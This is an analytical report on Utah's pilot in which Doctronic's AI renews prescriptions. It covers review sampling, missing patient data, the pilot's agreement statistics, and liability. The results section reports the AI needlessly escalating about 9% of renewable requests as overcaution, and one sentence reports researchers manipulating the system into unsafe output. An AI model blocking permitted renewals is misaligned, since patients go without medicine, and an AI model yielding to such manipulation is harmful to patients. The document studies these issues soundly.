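But sampling does little to protect patients treated before the flaw is found. In the larger programme, about 20 people a month would receive a dangerous order, and the sample would include only one of them on average. A short period of full review would not reliably find the flaw beforehand either. An AI with this error rate has a 78% chance of completing 250 renewals without making the error, so the state was right to demand more cases before Doctronic can advance.

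Doctronic must log every decision, so once an auditor finds a flaw, the company can search for earlier patients it affected and correct the system for everyone. This is an advantage over auditing a clinic, which can't trace and correct a tired doctor's habits in the same way. Doctronic's proposal also has a second AI check every conversation, including those outside the sample that humans review, but a second language model may miss the same errors as the first. The state sets a stricter rule for Nolla's trial, which must return to full human review after any severe adverse event.

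The American College of Physicians wants clear lines of responsibility and robust oversight before anyone considers reducing physician review. That condition is sound, but it doesn't require doctors to review every order forever. Checking a random sample is probably a better use of their time for low-risk drugs such as lisinopril, if outside doctors decide each case before seeing the AI's answer. Doctors should still review every apixaban order before release, because one bad renewal could cause a fatal bleed before anyone samples it.

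Utah could also test whether its reviewers are paying attention by slipping orders with known errors into their queue. If the reviewers approved many of these orders, their high rate of agreement with the AI would not justify moving it to the next phase.

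## What a prescriber needs to know about the patient

Even an attentive reviewer can catch only the errors that show up in the patient's information. An AI might renew lisinopril for someone whose kidneys have begun to fail. If neither the AI nor the doctor checking its work has a recent blood test, neither will detect the problem. H.R. 238 contains no rule about what patient information an AI must have before it prescribes. Utah's officials and its medical board argued over that question in the spring of 2026.

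### What a safe order rests on

A prescriber needs roughly six kinds of information, and an online system can get some of them much more easily than others:

| Information | Why it matters | What an online system can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The drug has to suit the illness | The patient's account, with the existing drug as a clue |
| Current drugs | Some combinations are dangerous | Pharmacy records, plus what the patient reports buying without a prescription |
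| Allergies | A second exposure can be worse than the first | The patient's account |
| Laboratory results | Kidney, liver and thyroid function affect the choice and dose | Whether the patient had a test, but often not the result |
| Vital signs | Blood pressure and pulse show whether some drugs are working, or working too well | A home reading, if the patient owns a monitor |
| Changes since the last visit | A pregnancy, new illness or hospital stay can make a good drug a bad one | The patient's account, with new prescriptions as clues |

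Doctronic's AI works from a photograph of the label, the Surescripts network and the patient's answers. Surescripts can show which drugs pharmacies have dispensed and when, but not whether the patient took them. It would also normally miss ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, which matters for anyone on a blood thinner.

A clinic's electronic health record covers much more than the Surescripts pharmacy data. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called the health record "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data "a fill record". The health record may show that a hospital stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data, or that a patient on sertraline has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder they didn't mention. It may also note an allergic reaction to a single dose, or a doctor's suspicion that the patient isn't taking the tablets.

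Patients can fill some of these gaps. The AI asks whether they have completed any blood tests that were due, but a completed test may still have had a bad result, and few patients could report their potassium level. One advantage of the AI is that it never skips a question when time is short. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported anecdotal feedback that the system sometimes took a more thorough history.

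An AI that started treatment would need even more information about the patient. To diagnose high blood pressure, for example, it would need several readings, which no pharmacy database holds.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) explained its objections in the 20 April letter asking for the trial's suspension. Zach Boyd, director of the AI office, and Mark Steinagel, director of the Division of Professional Licensing, replied for the state the next day.

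The board mainly argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, in which the prescriber considers whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the medicine still works. Boyd and Steinagel answered that the AI checks these things in every phase of the pilot, and that a doctor approves each renewal in the first phase. They described an assessment that "mirrors human clinical decision-making", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's copy of their reply.

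The AI's questions follow the board's list quite closely. But the reply was mostly about which questions the AI asks and who approves the order, and neither provides a blood test result or a blood pressure reading. The board didn't press this point either. It wrote about the need for reassessment in general, without naming a drug or any information the AI lacked.

The board also warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The state replied that patients must see a doctor, in person or by telehealth, at regular intervals. That is a reasonable answer if the intervals are short, but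 the signed agreement states only that the limit on renewals will vary by drug and follow the accepted standard of care.

The board's third complaint was that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals before launch. Boyd and Steinagel said that several medical professionals had done so and suggested many changes, a good number of which the state adopted. In a footnote, they also reminded the board that it should take such positions in public meetings. Relations have improved since. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the state to discuss proposed pilots, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy.

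### Whether to require health records

The memorandum of 6 May was about whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health record before its AI renews a drug, a narrower question than the one in the board's letter.

The office's main argument against a strict requirement was that human clinicians often renew drugs with limited information too. Emergency doctors may rely on Surescripts or the patient's word. Telehealth companies renew long-term drugs for people their clinicians have never met. Ordinary clinics process queues of refill requests in a hurry. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, if the drug is not a controlled substance and is on file at the pharmacy. The office concluded that a strict rule would hold the AI to a standard that several conventional ways of renewing prescriptions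 don't meet.

The office then conceded much of the argument against its comparison. It acknowledged that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, that a local pharmacist may remember them, and that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers.

The comparison is also a poor reason to let an AI work without the chart, because even a clinician rushing through a queue can open the record when something looks odd. The office also admitted that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited, so nobody knows how low the human standard is.

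The office considered three options:

- **Option A.** The AI could renew a drug only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B.** Doctronic would recommend one of those steps on the patient's first or second visit to the platform. If the patient refused, it would record the reason and carry on.
- **Option C.** Nothing would change.

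It recommended Option B, partly because Option A would exclude some of the people the pilot is most likely to help. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Option A is less harsh than that figure suggests, because those people could still take the free appointment. But it would also protect patients less than it seems to, because a video call with a new doctor doesn't include a kidney test.

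The office's other main reason was that Doctronic's drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the benefits of a health record that the memorandum itself names, which include kidney results for patients on metformin, liver results for patients on statins, and thyroid tests. Metformin, several statins and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, are all on the list.

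A rule for each drug would work better than any of the three options. Requiring a full record from someone renewing cetirizine for hay fever, who needs no blood test, would inconvenience them for almost no gain in safety. But chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, can upset the body's salts, so patients taking it need a blood test. The office proposed similar rules at the end of the memorandum. Chlorthalidone patients would need a blood test of salts and kidney function on file within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months.

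It isn't clear how much of this now binds Doctronic. *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, lists improved requirements for health records and a clearer process for certain drugs among the changes to the pilot. The Utah Office of AI Policy mentions neither in its published summary of contract changes.

### Testing the argument on particular drugs

Suppose a patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent strokes caused by an irregular heartbeat. Since the last prescription, a hospital has found a stomach ulcer, which could bleed badly. Pharmacy records might include a new prescription for pantoprazole, but doctors prescribe that for heartburn as well as ulcers.

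Besides bruising and planned operations, the office's proposed questions for apixaban patients cover black stools, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain and new painkillers such as aspirin. A patient whose ulcer isn't bleeding could truthfully answer no to all of these questions. The AI's general question about new medical events might reveal the ulcer, but only if the patient thinks to mention it. A more direct question would help, such as whether any doctor has found an ulcer or told the patient to stop a medicine.

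Refusing the renewal is also risky, because stopping apixaban raises the risk of a stroke. Somebody has to weigh that risk against the risk of a bleed, ideally with the hospital's notes. The board's position is strongest on this point. The office partly accepted it by proposing a first supply of only 30 days, with reviews twice a year after the day-90 visit to a doctor. The patient with the ulcer could still receive the first 30 days of tablets.

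Nonalgorithmic names two other drugs on Doctronic's list that need blood tests for safe use, levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan. The two drugs need different rules. Too much levothyroxine can weaken bones and disturb the heart's rhythm, while too little leaves the patient tired and cold. These symptoms are vague, so the prescriber relies on a thyroid test, usually done about once a year when the dose is stable. Because the harm tends to build slowly, a 90-day renewal without a doctor seems reasonable if the last result was normal and less than a year old.

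Sacubitril-valsartan treats heart failure and can raise potassium or damage the kidneys. High potassium may cause no symptoms before it causes a dangerous heart rhythm, so even an excellent interview could miss it. Only a blood test can rule it out, and the AI should not renew this drug without a recent test. Taking the drug with lisinopril can also cause severe swelling of the face and throat, but pharmacy records from Surescripts should show a recent lisinopril prescription.

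The state has a better case with lisinopril. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, pointed out that Doctronic can't measure a patient's blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can. Without a reading, the AI could keep renewing a dose that isn't working, which is the kind of inferior treatment the board feared. Refusing to renew would usually be worse, though, because the patient's blood pressure would probably rise further. A sensible compromise is to renew for 30 days and ask for a reading from a home monitor or the pharmacy before the next renewal. Lisinopril can also raise potassium, so the patient still needs occasional blood tests.

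The state has removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, from Doctronic's list. It removed flecainide after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about drugs of its type. Flecainide can trigger fatal heart rhythms in people with damaged hearts, so it can become dangerous for a patient who has had a heart attack since the last prescription. The office recommended removing other heart-rhythm drugs for the same reason. The state's summary of contract changes gives no reason for removing butalbital. The reason was probably the risk of dependence, because butalbital is a barbiturate and frequent use can make headaches worse.

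### Escalating when data is missing

Doctronic relies heavily on escalation to catch difficult cases. Jaiswal and colleagues argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026 that this safeguard has a basic limit: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted by Nonalgorithmic). They noted that public materials do not show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes.

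A rule that sends patients with high potassium to a doctor does nothing if the AI never receives a potassium result. The AI would approve the sacubitril-valsartan with no sign that anything was wrong.

Other prescription software has the same weakness. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a test in which two junior pharmacists checked prescriptions with and without an AI's help. The AI had no information about patients' earlier drugs, allergies, or kidney and liver function, and the researchers acknowledged that some doses can't be fully judged without laboratory results.

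A rule can require the AI to refer a patient to a doctor when data is missing. For example, the AI can escalate solely because it has no potassium result from the past six months. The office's proposed blood-test rules for apixaban and chlorthalidone work this way. The drawback is that many patients without an accessible record would go to a doctor, so the AI would complete fewer renewals by itself.

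This fix works only for information that is expected. Prescribers can schedule a potassium test, so a missing one is easy to detect. An ulcer diagnosis isn't scheduled, so if the hospital's notes never reach Doctronic and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI has no sign that anything is missing, and the objection from Jaiswal and colleagues still applies.

### Where an information requirement could come from

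H.R. 238 leaves the question to the states and the FDA, and either could answer it.

The Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice* (2023) already requires human clinicians who prescribe remotely to first obtain the patient's clinical history, establish a diagnosis and identify any reasons not to use the drug. In telemedicine, they may not prescribe "based solely on" an online questionnaire, an email or a patient-supplied history. Before that ban became law, the legal blog Health Law Advisor interpreted it as outlawing prescriptions without a live consultation.

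Doctronic might have satisfied the statute anyway, since it also checks Surescripts, but the state didn't require it to prove this. The agreement treats the AI as complying with these rules as long as it follows the workflow in the company's own proposal. A state can therefore waive a sensible information requirement for the product for which it matters most.

The agreement seems to leave one useful part of the telehealth statute in force. A telehealth provider must ask whether the patient wants a report sent to their usual provider, and must send it within two weeks unless the patient objects. Nau worried that a patient's usual doctor wouldn't know about a renewal without searching for it. This duty would largely solve that problem if Doctronic carries it out.

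A legislature that wanted to satisfy condition (A) of H.R. 238 could write more precise rules, such as letting an AI renew levothyroxine only with a thyroid test result from the past year. But if the AI's authority to prescribe depended on the test, a prescription issued without one would be invalid, and the pharmacist would have no way of knowing. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the company that runs the AI to have the result, and fining it if it doesn't, while leaving the prescription valid.

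The FDA could set the same requirement nationally. If it used its De Novo process for an AI that renews heart drugs, it could write a special control requiring a recent potassium result for sacubitril-valsartan. The simulated cases in its discussion paper could also include patients whose results are missing, out of date or inconsistent with what the patient reports. The agency is better placed than 50 state legislatures to write these rules, because patients on a given drug need the same blood tests in every state.

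So far the FDA has set no such requirement for Utah's pilots. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, called the agency's silence about such a novel device "quite stunning", according to Deseret News. H.R. 238 would not guarantee such a requirement either. On the broad reading of condition (B), a state could let the eye-image AI renew sacubitril-valsartan even if the FDA had never considered whether the AI needed a potassium result.

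## What the measured results show

In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that its AI recommended. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious harm. These results are encouraging for a supervised trial, but they cover too few patients and rely too heavily on the company's own doctors to show that the AI could prescribe safely by itself.

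### What would count as evidence

The easiest thing to measure is agreement, or how often the AI and a doctor reach the same decision on the same request. But the AI can agree with a doctor and still be wrong. A case counts as a success if both overlook a patient's failing kidneys, and as a failure if the AI spots a drug interaction that the doctor misses.

A better measure would be whether each decision was correct. Independent clinicians would judge the order against the patient's full medical record, without knowing whether an AI or a human had made it. They would need information that the AI lacked, or they would miss the same problems it did. Even then, good clinicians would disagree on some borderline cases.

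Patients care most about what happens to them after a prescription. For lisinopril, researchers could track blood pressure, potassium levels, emergency visits and days without tablets. These outcomes take months to collect, and serious harm from a routine renewal is probably so rare that a study would need thousands of patients to detect it.

Whichever measure researchers use, they need the same figure for human prescribers. If AI made a harmful mistake in 1% of renewals, that would be worse than ordinary clinics if their rate were 0.2%, but better if it were 3%.

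Utah has so far published mainly agreement figures, with no human comparison group.

### The first five months

The state released the pilot's five-month results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. A doctor then reviewed each case, agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and wanted more information, such as a lab result, about the other 9%.

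When the first doctor didn't approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

For every 100 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
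| The AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and the second doctor accepted the renewal | 4 |
| The AI recommended renewal and neither doctor accepted it | 2 |
| The AI escalated the case and the doctor agreed | 19 |
| The AI escalated the case and the doctor thought this overly cautious | 9 |

The first doctor judged about 75 of the 100 requests fit to renew: the 66 that the AI also approved and the 9 that it escalated needlessly. A program that approved every request would therefore have scored about 75%. Doctronic's AI did clearly better, at 91%, so it was sorting the requests rather than approving them all.

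The AI also let through some requests that needed more attention. The first doctor wanted a closer look at about 25 of the 100 requests, and the AI escalated only 19 of those, so by this strict standard it let through about a quarter. By the more lenient standard, which counts only the renewals that neither doctor accepted, it let through 2 of about 21.

The doctors used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, so the 91% figure is weak evidence that the AI had gathered the right information. Some doctors evidently thought it hadn't, since they asked for laboratory results. These requests, from the company's own reviewers, modestly support the medical board's worry about what the AI doesn't know.

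It is also unclear how precise the percentages are. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the doctors had reviewed 200 recommended renewals, for example, 91% agreement would be compatible with a long-run rate from about 86% to 94%.

The nine needless escalations are the less worrying kind of error, if a doctor deals with them promptly. The state's AI office wrote that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome", and that the office was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

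Tuning would help only if the AI could tell needless escalations from necessary ones. If Doctronic loosened the system until it approved half of the 28 escalated requests, and the AI chose them no better than at random, about 4 would be requests the doctors were happy to renew and about 10 would be requests they wanted to see. A change that large should also restart the count of reviewed cases, because the earlier results would come from a different system.

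### Why some reports give 97%

According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic has publicly described its results as 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. The 97% is a real result, but calling it "agreement" is generous because a renewal counts if either of two doctors accepts it.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first one had questioned, and could decide that the AI was right. If no second doctor reviewed the 66 renewals that the first one approved, this procedure could only raise the AI's score. A fairer method would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second doctor, without revealing what the first one decided.

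Asking for a second opinion still makes sense because doctors disagree with each other. In most of the disputed cases, the second doctor didn't think the extra information was necessary. The two doctors therefore disagreed on about 4 of every 72 recommended renewals, or 6%, and might have disagreed on more if second doctors had reviewed every case. An AI could hardly agree with one doctor much more often than another doctor would.

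At 91%, Doctronic's result would fall short of Legion Health's and Nolla Health's thresholds in Utah's other trials, while at 97% it would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. The state should specify whose agreement counts and what happens after a disagreement, since those rules could decide whether a company advances. It should also report the first doctor's verdict separately, because there will be no second opinion once doctors stop checking every order.

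### January to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published it on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

That is at most 26% of the 2,317 requests. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of them, the total would have been about 1,670. The 26% and the earlier 72% most likely have different denominators. The 72% seems to cover only cases in which the AI reached a decision, while the 2,317 may include patients who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list.

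If the AI was still recommending renewal in 72% of the cases it decided, fewer than 600 renewals would mean fewer than about 830 decisions. Roughly 1,500 requests would then have ended before the AI made a decision. "Completed" could also mean something narrower, such as renewals that no doctor had to change. The state could clear this up by publishing a count for each step, from the first click to the pharmacy.

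The lost requests matter for safety too. Some of those patients presumably went to their usual doctor, and some may have gone without their medicine. Patients who went without could be harmed without anyone recording an AI error, because the AI never made a decision about them.

The nine-month data also include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns, in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic gives no denominator for the 13, and the rate depends heavily on it:

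- If the 13 came from all of the renewals that the AI completed, the rate was at least 2.2%, or about one in 46.
- If they came from all 2,317 requests, the rate was about 0.6%.
- If they came from a review of only 100 renewals, the rate was 13%.

It seems most likely that Doctronic's own doctors flagged the 13 cases. In the five-month data, about 3% of the recommended renewals were accepted by neither doctor, which is the remainder of the company's 97% figure. At that rate, 13 cases would come from about 430 renewals, which fits a total below 600. But the cases may instead come from a new review that the state has begun with 10 volunteer clinicians, which would make the findings more independent and possibly more worrying.

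Thirteen cases in 600 renewals are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely; it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.7%.

A flagged renewal is a disputed decision, not an injury. During this phase a doctor had to authorise every order, so the reviewers should have caught these cases before the patients received any tablets. Without that review, the AI would presumably have sent the orders to the pharmacy. The 13 cases are therefore more useful than the absence of injuries for judging an unsupervised AI.

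The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) explained in its reply to the medical board that when the AI and a doctor disagree, a further review scores the case for risk. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that no disagreement had scored above "minor-to-moderate risk", based on Doctronic's analysis of only its first two monthly reports. The state should publish the scores for the 13 disagreements and the drugs involved, because 13 disagreements over apixaban would be a good reason to remove it from the list, while the same number over the length of a hay fever prescription would mean little.

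The low volume helps explain why the pilot has moved so slowly. Each of the nine drug groups needs 250 renewals. If only completed renewals count, at most two groups could have reached that number, because fewer than 600 renewals were completed.

### What the absence of serious harm can show

Even if none of about 600 renewals had led to serious harm, 600 would be too few to show that serious harm almost never happens.

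If the true chance of serious harm is *p* for each renewal, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *n* is large, this bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 600 renewals, the bound is about 3/600, or 0.5%.

Even if 600 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 0.5%. If the true rate were 0.4%, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing no serious harm in 600 renewals. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be about 55%, so the test would more likely than not find no serious harm even though the AI was harming people. A national service that renewed 20,000 prescriptions a month at the 0.5% rate would seriously harm 100 patients a month.

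Ruling out lower rates takes far more cases than Utah is collecting:

| Rate of serious harm to rule out | Clean renewals needed | Time at 600 renewals every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 9 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Nearly 4 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | More than 37 years |

Utah's agreements can last three years at most. At its recent pace, Doctronic's pilot would end with fewer than 2,400 completed renewals, too few to rule out a problem rate of one in 1,000 even if nothing went wrong. Adding patients or states could provide enough renewals, but adding drugs would only partly help, because the AI may be safe with one drug and dangerous with another.

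The 600 renewals are weaker evidence than the formula suggests. If they were spread evenly over Doctronic's roughly 190 drugs, each drug would have about three. Even a drug with 50 clean renewals would have an upper bound of 6%. Many of the renewals also come from the same people. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients renewing a second or third drug almost at once. Three safe renewals for one healthy patient give the state less evidence than one each for three different patients.

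The formula also works only if someone notices the harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, which is different from checking what happened to each patient. A patient who goes to hospital with high potassium may never connect it with an online renewal six weeks earlier, and the hospital may not know an AI was involved. If only half of serious injuries were reported, 600 renewals with no reported serious injury would give an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of serious injury, not 0.5%.

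Most important, doctors checked these orders. A clean safety record would show that the AI and its reviewers were reasonably safe together. It would be much weaker evidence that the AI is safe alone, because the reviewers were there to stop its worst decisions.

Security researchers manipulated Doctronic's system into producing unsafe medical output, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), although the state judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

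Utah could learn more from the same number of patients by looking for early signs of trouble. High potassium is much more common than a fatal heart rhythm, and a gap between prescriptions is more common than a stroke. If Doctronic contacted every patient 30 days after a renewal and asked about side effects, missed doses and hospital visits, even 600 renewals would provide useful evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy planned instead to collect most outcome measures in later phases, once it was more confident about safety, but doctors will check less in those phases. It would be better to start now, so that the state has a baseline for comparison.

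### The study behind the 99% figure

Before the pilot had any results, its supporters relied on a study, released by Doctronic in July 2025, that compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), the AI's diagnosis matched the clinicians' in about 80% of cases, and its treatment plan aligned with theirs in 99.2%.

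The diagnoses matched in about 400 cases and the treatment plans in 496, so the plans must have matched in at least 96 of the 100 or so cases where the diagnoses didn't. A doctor might call an illness a cold while the AI calls it a mild sinus infection, and both might recommend rest, fluids and a painkiller. This made treatment plans an easy test, because an AI can get the plan right with the wrong diagnosis when several illnesses have the same simple treatment. The mistake may matter only for the unusual patient who has something worse.

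Doctronic gave the result to Utah's regulators, according to Deseret News. The Department of Commerce then said it showed that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, Axios reports. That claim goes further than the study does. Urgent care mostly involves new, short-term problems, so an AI could be excellent at treating sore throats but poor at renewing prescriptions for long-term drugs.

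Doctronic also advertises that the study found "zero clinical hallucinations", meaning the AI invented no medical facts. By the rule of three, finding none in 500 consultations is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, or about one in 167.

When doctors in the pilot reviewed actual renewals, they agreed with 91% at first look, compared with the 99% figure from the earlier study. The two numbers measure different things, and a doctor who must sign an order may be stricter than one comparing treatment plans for a study. Still, the study was a poor guide to how often doctors would accept the AI's renewals, and the company and the state now have little reason to keep using its figure.

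The study may understate current performance. AI has improved quickly since mid-2025, and a newer model might do better on both diagnosis and renewals. Doctronic could easily test this by running its latest system on the same 500 consultations, and on the renewals its doctors have already reviewed, before changing the system patients use.

### The missing comparison with human prescribers

In England, the PRACtICe study for the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, found an error in about one in 20 prescription items from general practices and a severe error in about one in 550. The study dates from 2012, but it gives a rough idea of the human error rate an AI has to beat. By the rule of three, Doctronic would need about 1,650 renewals without a severe error to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below one in 550.

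Comparing the English figure of one in 20 with Utah's 13 flagged renewals doesn't show that the AI is safer. The English researchers searched patients' records for mistakes, including missed blood tests. Doctronic's doctors worked from what the AI had collected, so they would have missed many errors of that kind. The English figure also covers new prescriptions, which leave more room for error than renewals do.

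Utah has no comparable local figure. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated that the safety and effectiveness of AI renewal in ordinary patients could not yet "be characterized with confidence". One reason it gave was self-selection. People who choose to renew a drug through a chatbot may be younger and healthier than average, which would make the AI's results look better. They may also have no regular doctor and no recent blood tests, which would make renewals harder to get right, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

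Trials in which an AI advises a human, such as the one with two junior pharmacists, don't show how well an AI would prescribe alone. An AI can be a useful adviser because a person ignores its bad suggestions, and no one would do that if it prescribed alone.

Outside evaluation has been slow to arrive. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, a summary by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute of a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, said there was little information about the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation. The volunteers' review and the outside evaluators that Utah announced in October partly address these concerns. The American College of Physicians wants independently validated evidence and proper reporting of adverse events before an AI renews prescriptions without a doctor's review. This demand is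 reasonable and would be easier to meet if the evaluators could see patients' full records as well as the AI's logs.

The fairest test would be a randomised trial that assigned patients who asked for a renewal to either the AI or an ordinary clinic. Random assignment would deal with self-selection by making the two groups alike on average. Reviewers who didn't know which group a patient was in would judge each decision from the full record, and researchers would follow all the patients for several months.

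Such a trial could detect common problems fairly easily, but not rare ones. If ordinary clinics seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 and the AI harmed two, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A more practical trial might have 2,000 in each group and measure errors, abnormal blood tests and interruptions in treatment. It would be too small to show whether the AI causes slightly more deaths than doctors do. To find that out, the state would have to track patients for as long as the AI prescribed.

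## Who answers for a harmful AI prescription

Any prescriber who treats enough patients will eventually harm one by mistake. When a doctor does, the licensing board can discipline the doctor, the patient can sue for compensation, and the government can impose penalties if the doctor broke a specific law. H.R. 238 would let software prescribe without settling how discipline, compensation or penalties would work.

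Every AI prescriber has a company behind it, which a harmed patient can sue. The law has no framework for suing the machine itself, according to Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, in Medical Economics' *When AI practices medicine, who gets sued?* It is harder to say what the patient would have to prove and what defences the company would have.

### Discipline, compensation and penalties

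| | When a physician errs | When an AI errs under H.R. 238 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | The state board can reprimand the doctor, require training, or suspend or revoke the licence | No board has power over the AI unless the state's statute provides for one |
| Compensation | The patient sues for malpractice, and the doctor's insurer usually pays | The patient probably has to sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product |
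| Regulatory penalties | Authorities can fine or prosecute a doctor who broke a specific law | The FDA can order a recall, withdraw its authorisation or take the company to court |

Discipline and penalties mainly protect future patients. Only compensation helps the patient who has already suffered harm.

Utah has given up most of its power to discipline anyone over Doctronic's prescription renewals, including doctors whose only role is to have their names on them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's copy of the agreement, if the company fails to meet its obligations, the state's AI office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Cancelling it would be somewhat like revoking a licence, but it would cut off every patient at once, whereas a clinic can stay open when a board suspends one of its doctors.

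The state could also have used the agreement to require restitution to users, as Utah's AI law allowed, but it didn't.

### Malpractice and product liability

To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent doctor in the same field, and caused an injury by doing so. The court judges the specific decision made about that patient, so a doctor with an excellent record still loses if the decision was careless and caused harm.

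In a product liability claim, the patient must usually show that the product had a defective design, a manufacturing defect, or inadequate warnings. Every copy of a program is normally the same, so most claims over an AI prescriber would concern its design or warnings.

The difference between malpractice and product liability matters most for an AI that is better than doctors on average but sometimes makes mistakes that no doctor would. Suppose it renews a drug despite an obvious interaction with another medicine on the patient's list. The patient should win under the malpractice standard but could lose under product liability. The company could argue that the design is sound because it harms fewer patients than doctors do, and that no available design would have avoided this error without causing others.

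Courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product. But in May 2025, a federal trial court ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a companion chatbot and a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim over defective design. The claim survived the company's terms-of-service disclaimers, according to *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026). The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal, so other courts are free to disagree.

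Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) sorts earlier medical software cases into three main scenarios, one of which involves defects in software that hospitals use to manage care. In one such case, *Lowe v. Cerner*, a federal appeals court in 2022 revived a claim that confusing ordering software had led to a gap in a patient's monitoring after surgery. But people still made the medical decisions in that hospital. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether an AI company bears a prescriber's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

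The type of claim can also affect how much the patient receives. Utah caps compensation for pain and suffering at $450,000 in most malpractice cases, but not in product liability cases. An AI company might therefore prefer a court to treat its software as a health care provider when the injury is severe, and as a product when only a careless doctor would make the error.

### Who receives the warning

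Drug companies have a duty to warn about the dangers of their products. Under the learned intermediary rule, a company normally meets that duty by warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can decide which risks matter. If the doctor fails to pass on a warning, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

If an AI prescribes a drug without a doctor, the drug company could argue that the AI has taken the doctor's place as the recipient of its warnings. Software can read and retain every drug label, so in some ways it's a better recipient than a busy doctor. But the rule also depends on the intermediary having a duty to the patient. For doctors, malpractice and informed consent law enforce that duty, as Etkin and Joralemon explain. If nobody has that duty for the AI, the rule would protect the drug company and leave the patient with no one to hold responsible for a missing warning.

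A 1974 vaccine case, *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, suggests that courts would require a warning to the patient. A nurse at a public clinic gave a baby a polio vaccine without a doctor assessing the child. The appeals court held that the manufacturer could not rely on an absent doctor to give the warning and had to make sure it reached the family. H.R. 238 would not clearly change this, because its definition of "practitioner" would apply only within section 503(b), and the learned intermediary rule comes from state law.

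For many drugs, the question of liability will matter less than it seems. Most prescriptions are for generics, and the Supreme Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients generally can't sue generic manufacturers for inadequate warnings, because federal law doesn't let them change their labels. Apixaban, the blood thinner on Doctronic's list, already comes with an FDA-approved patient guide.

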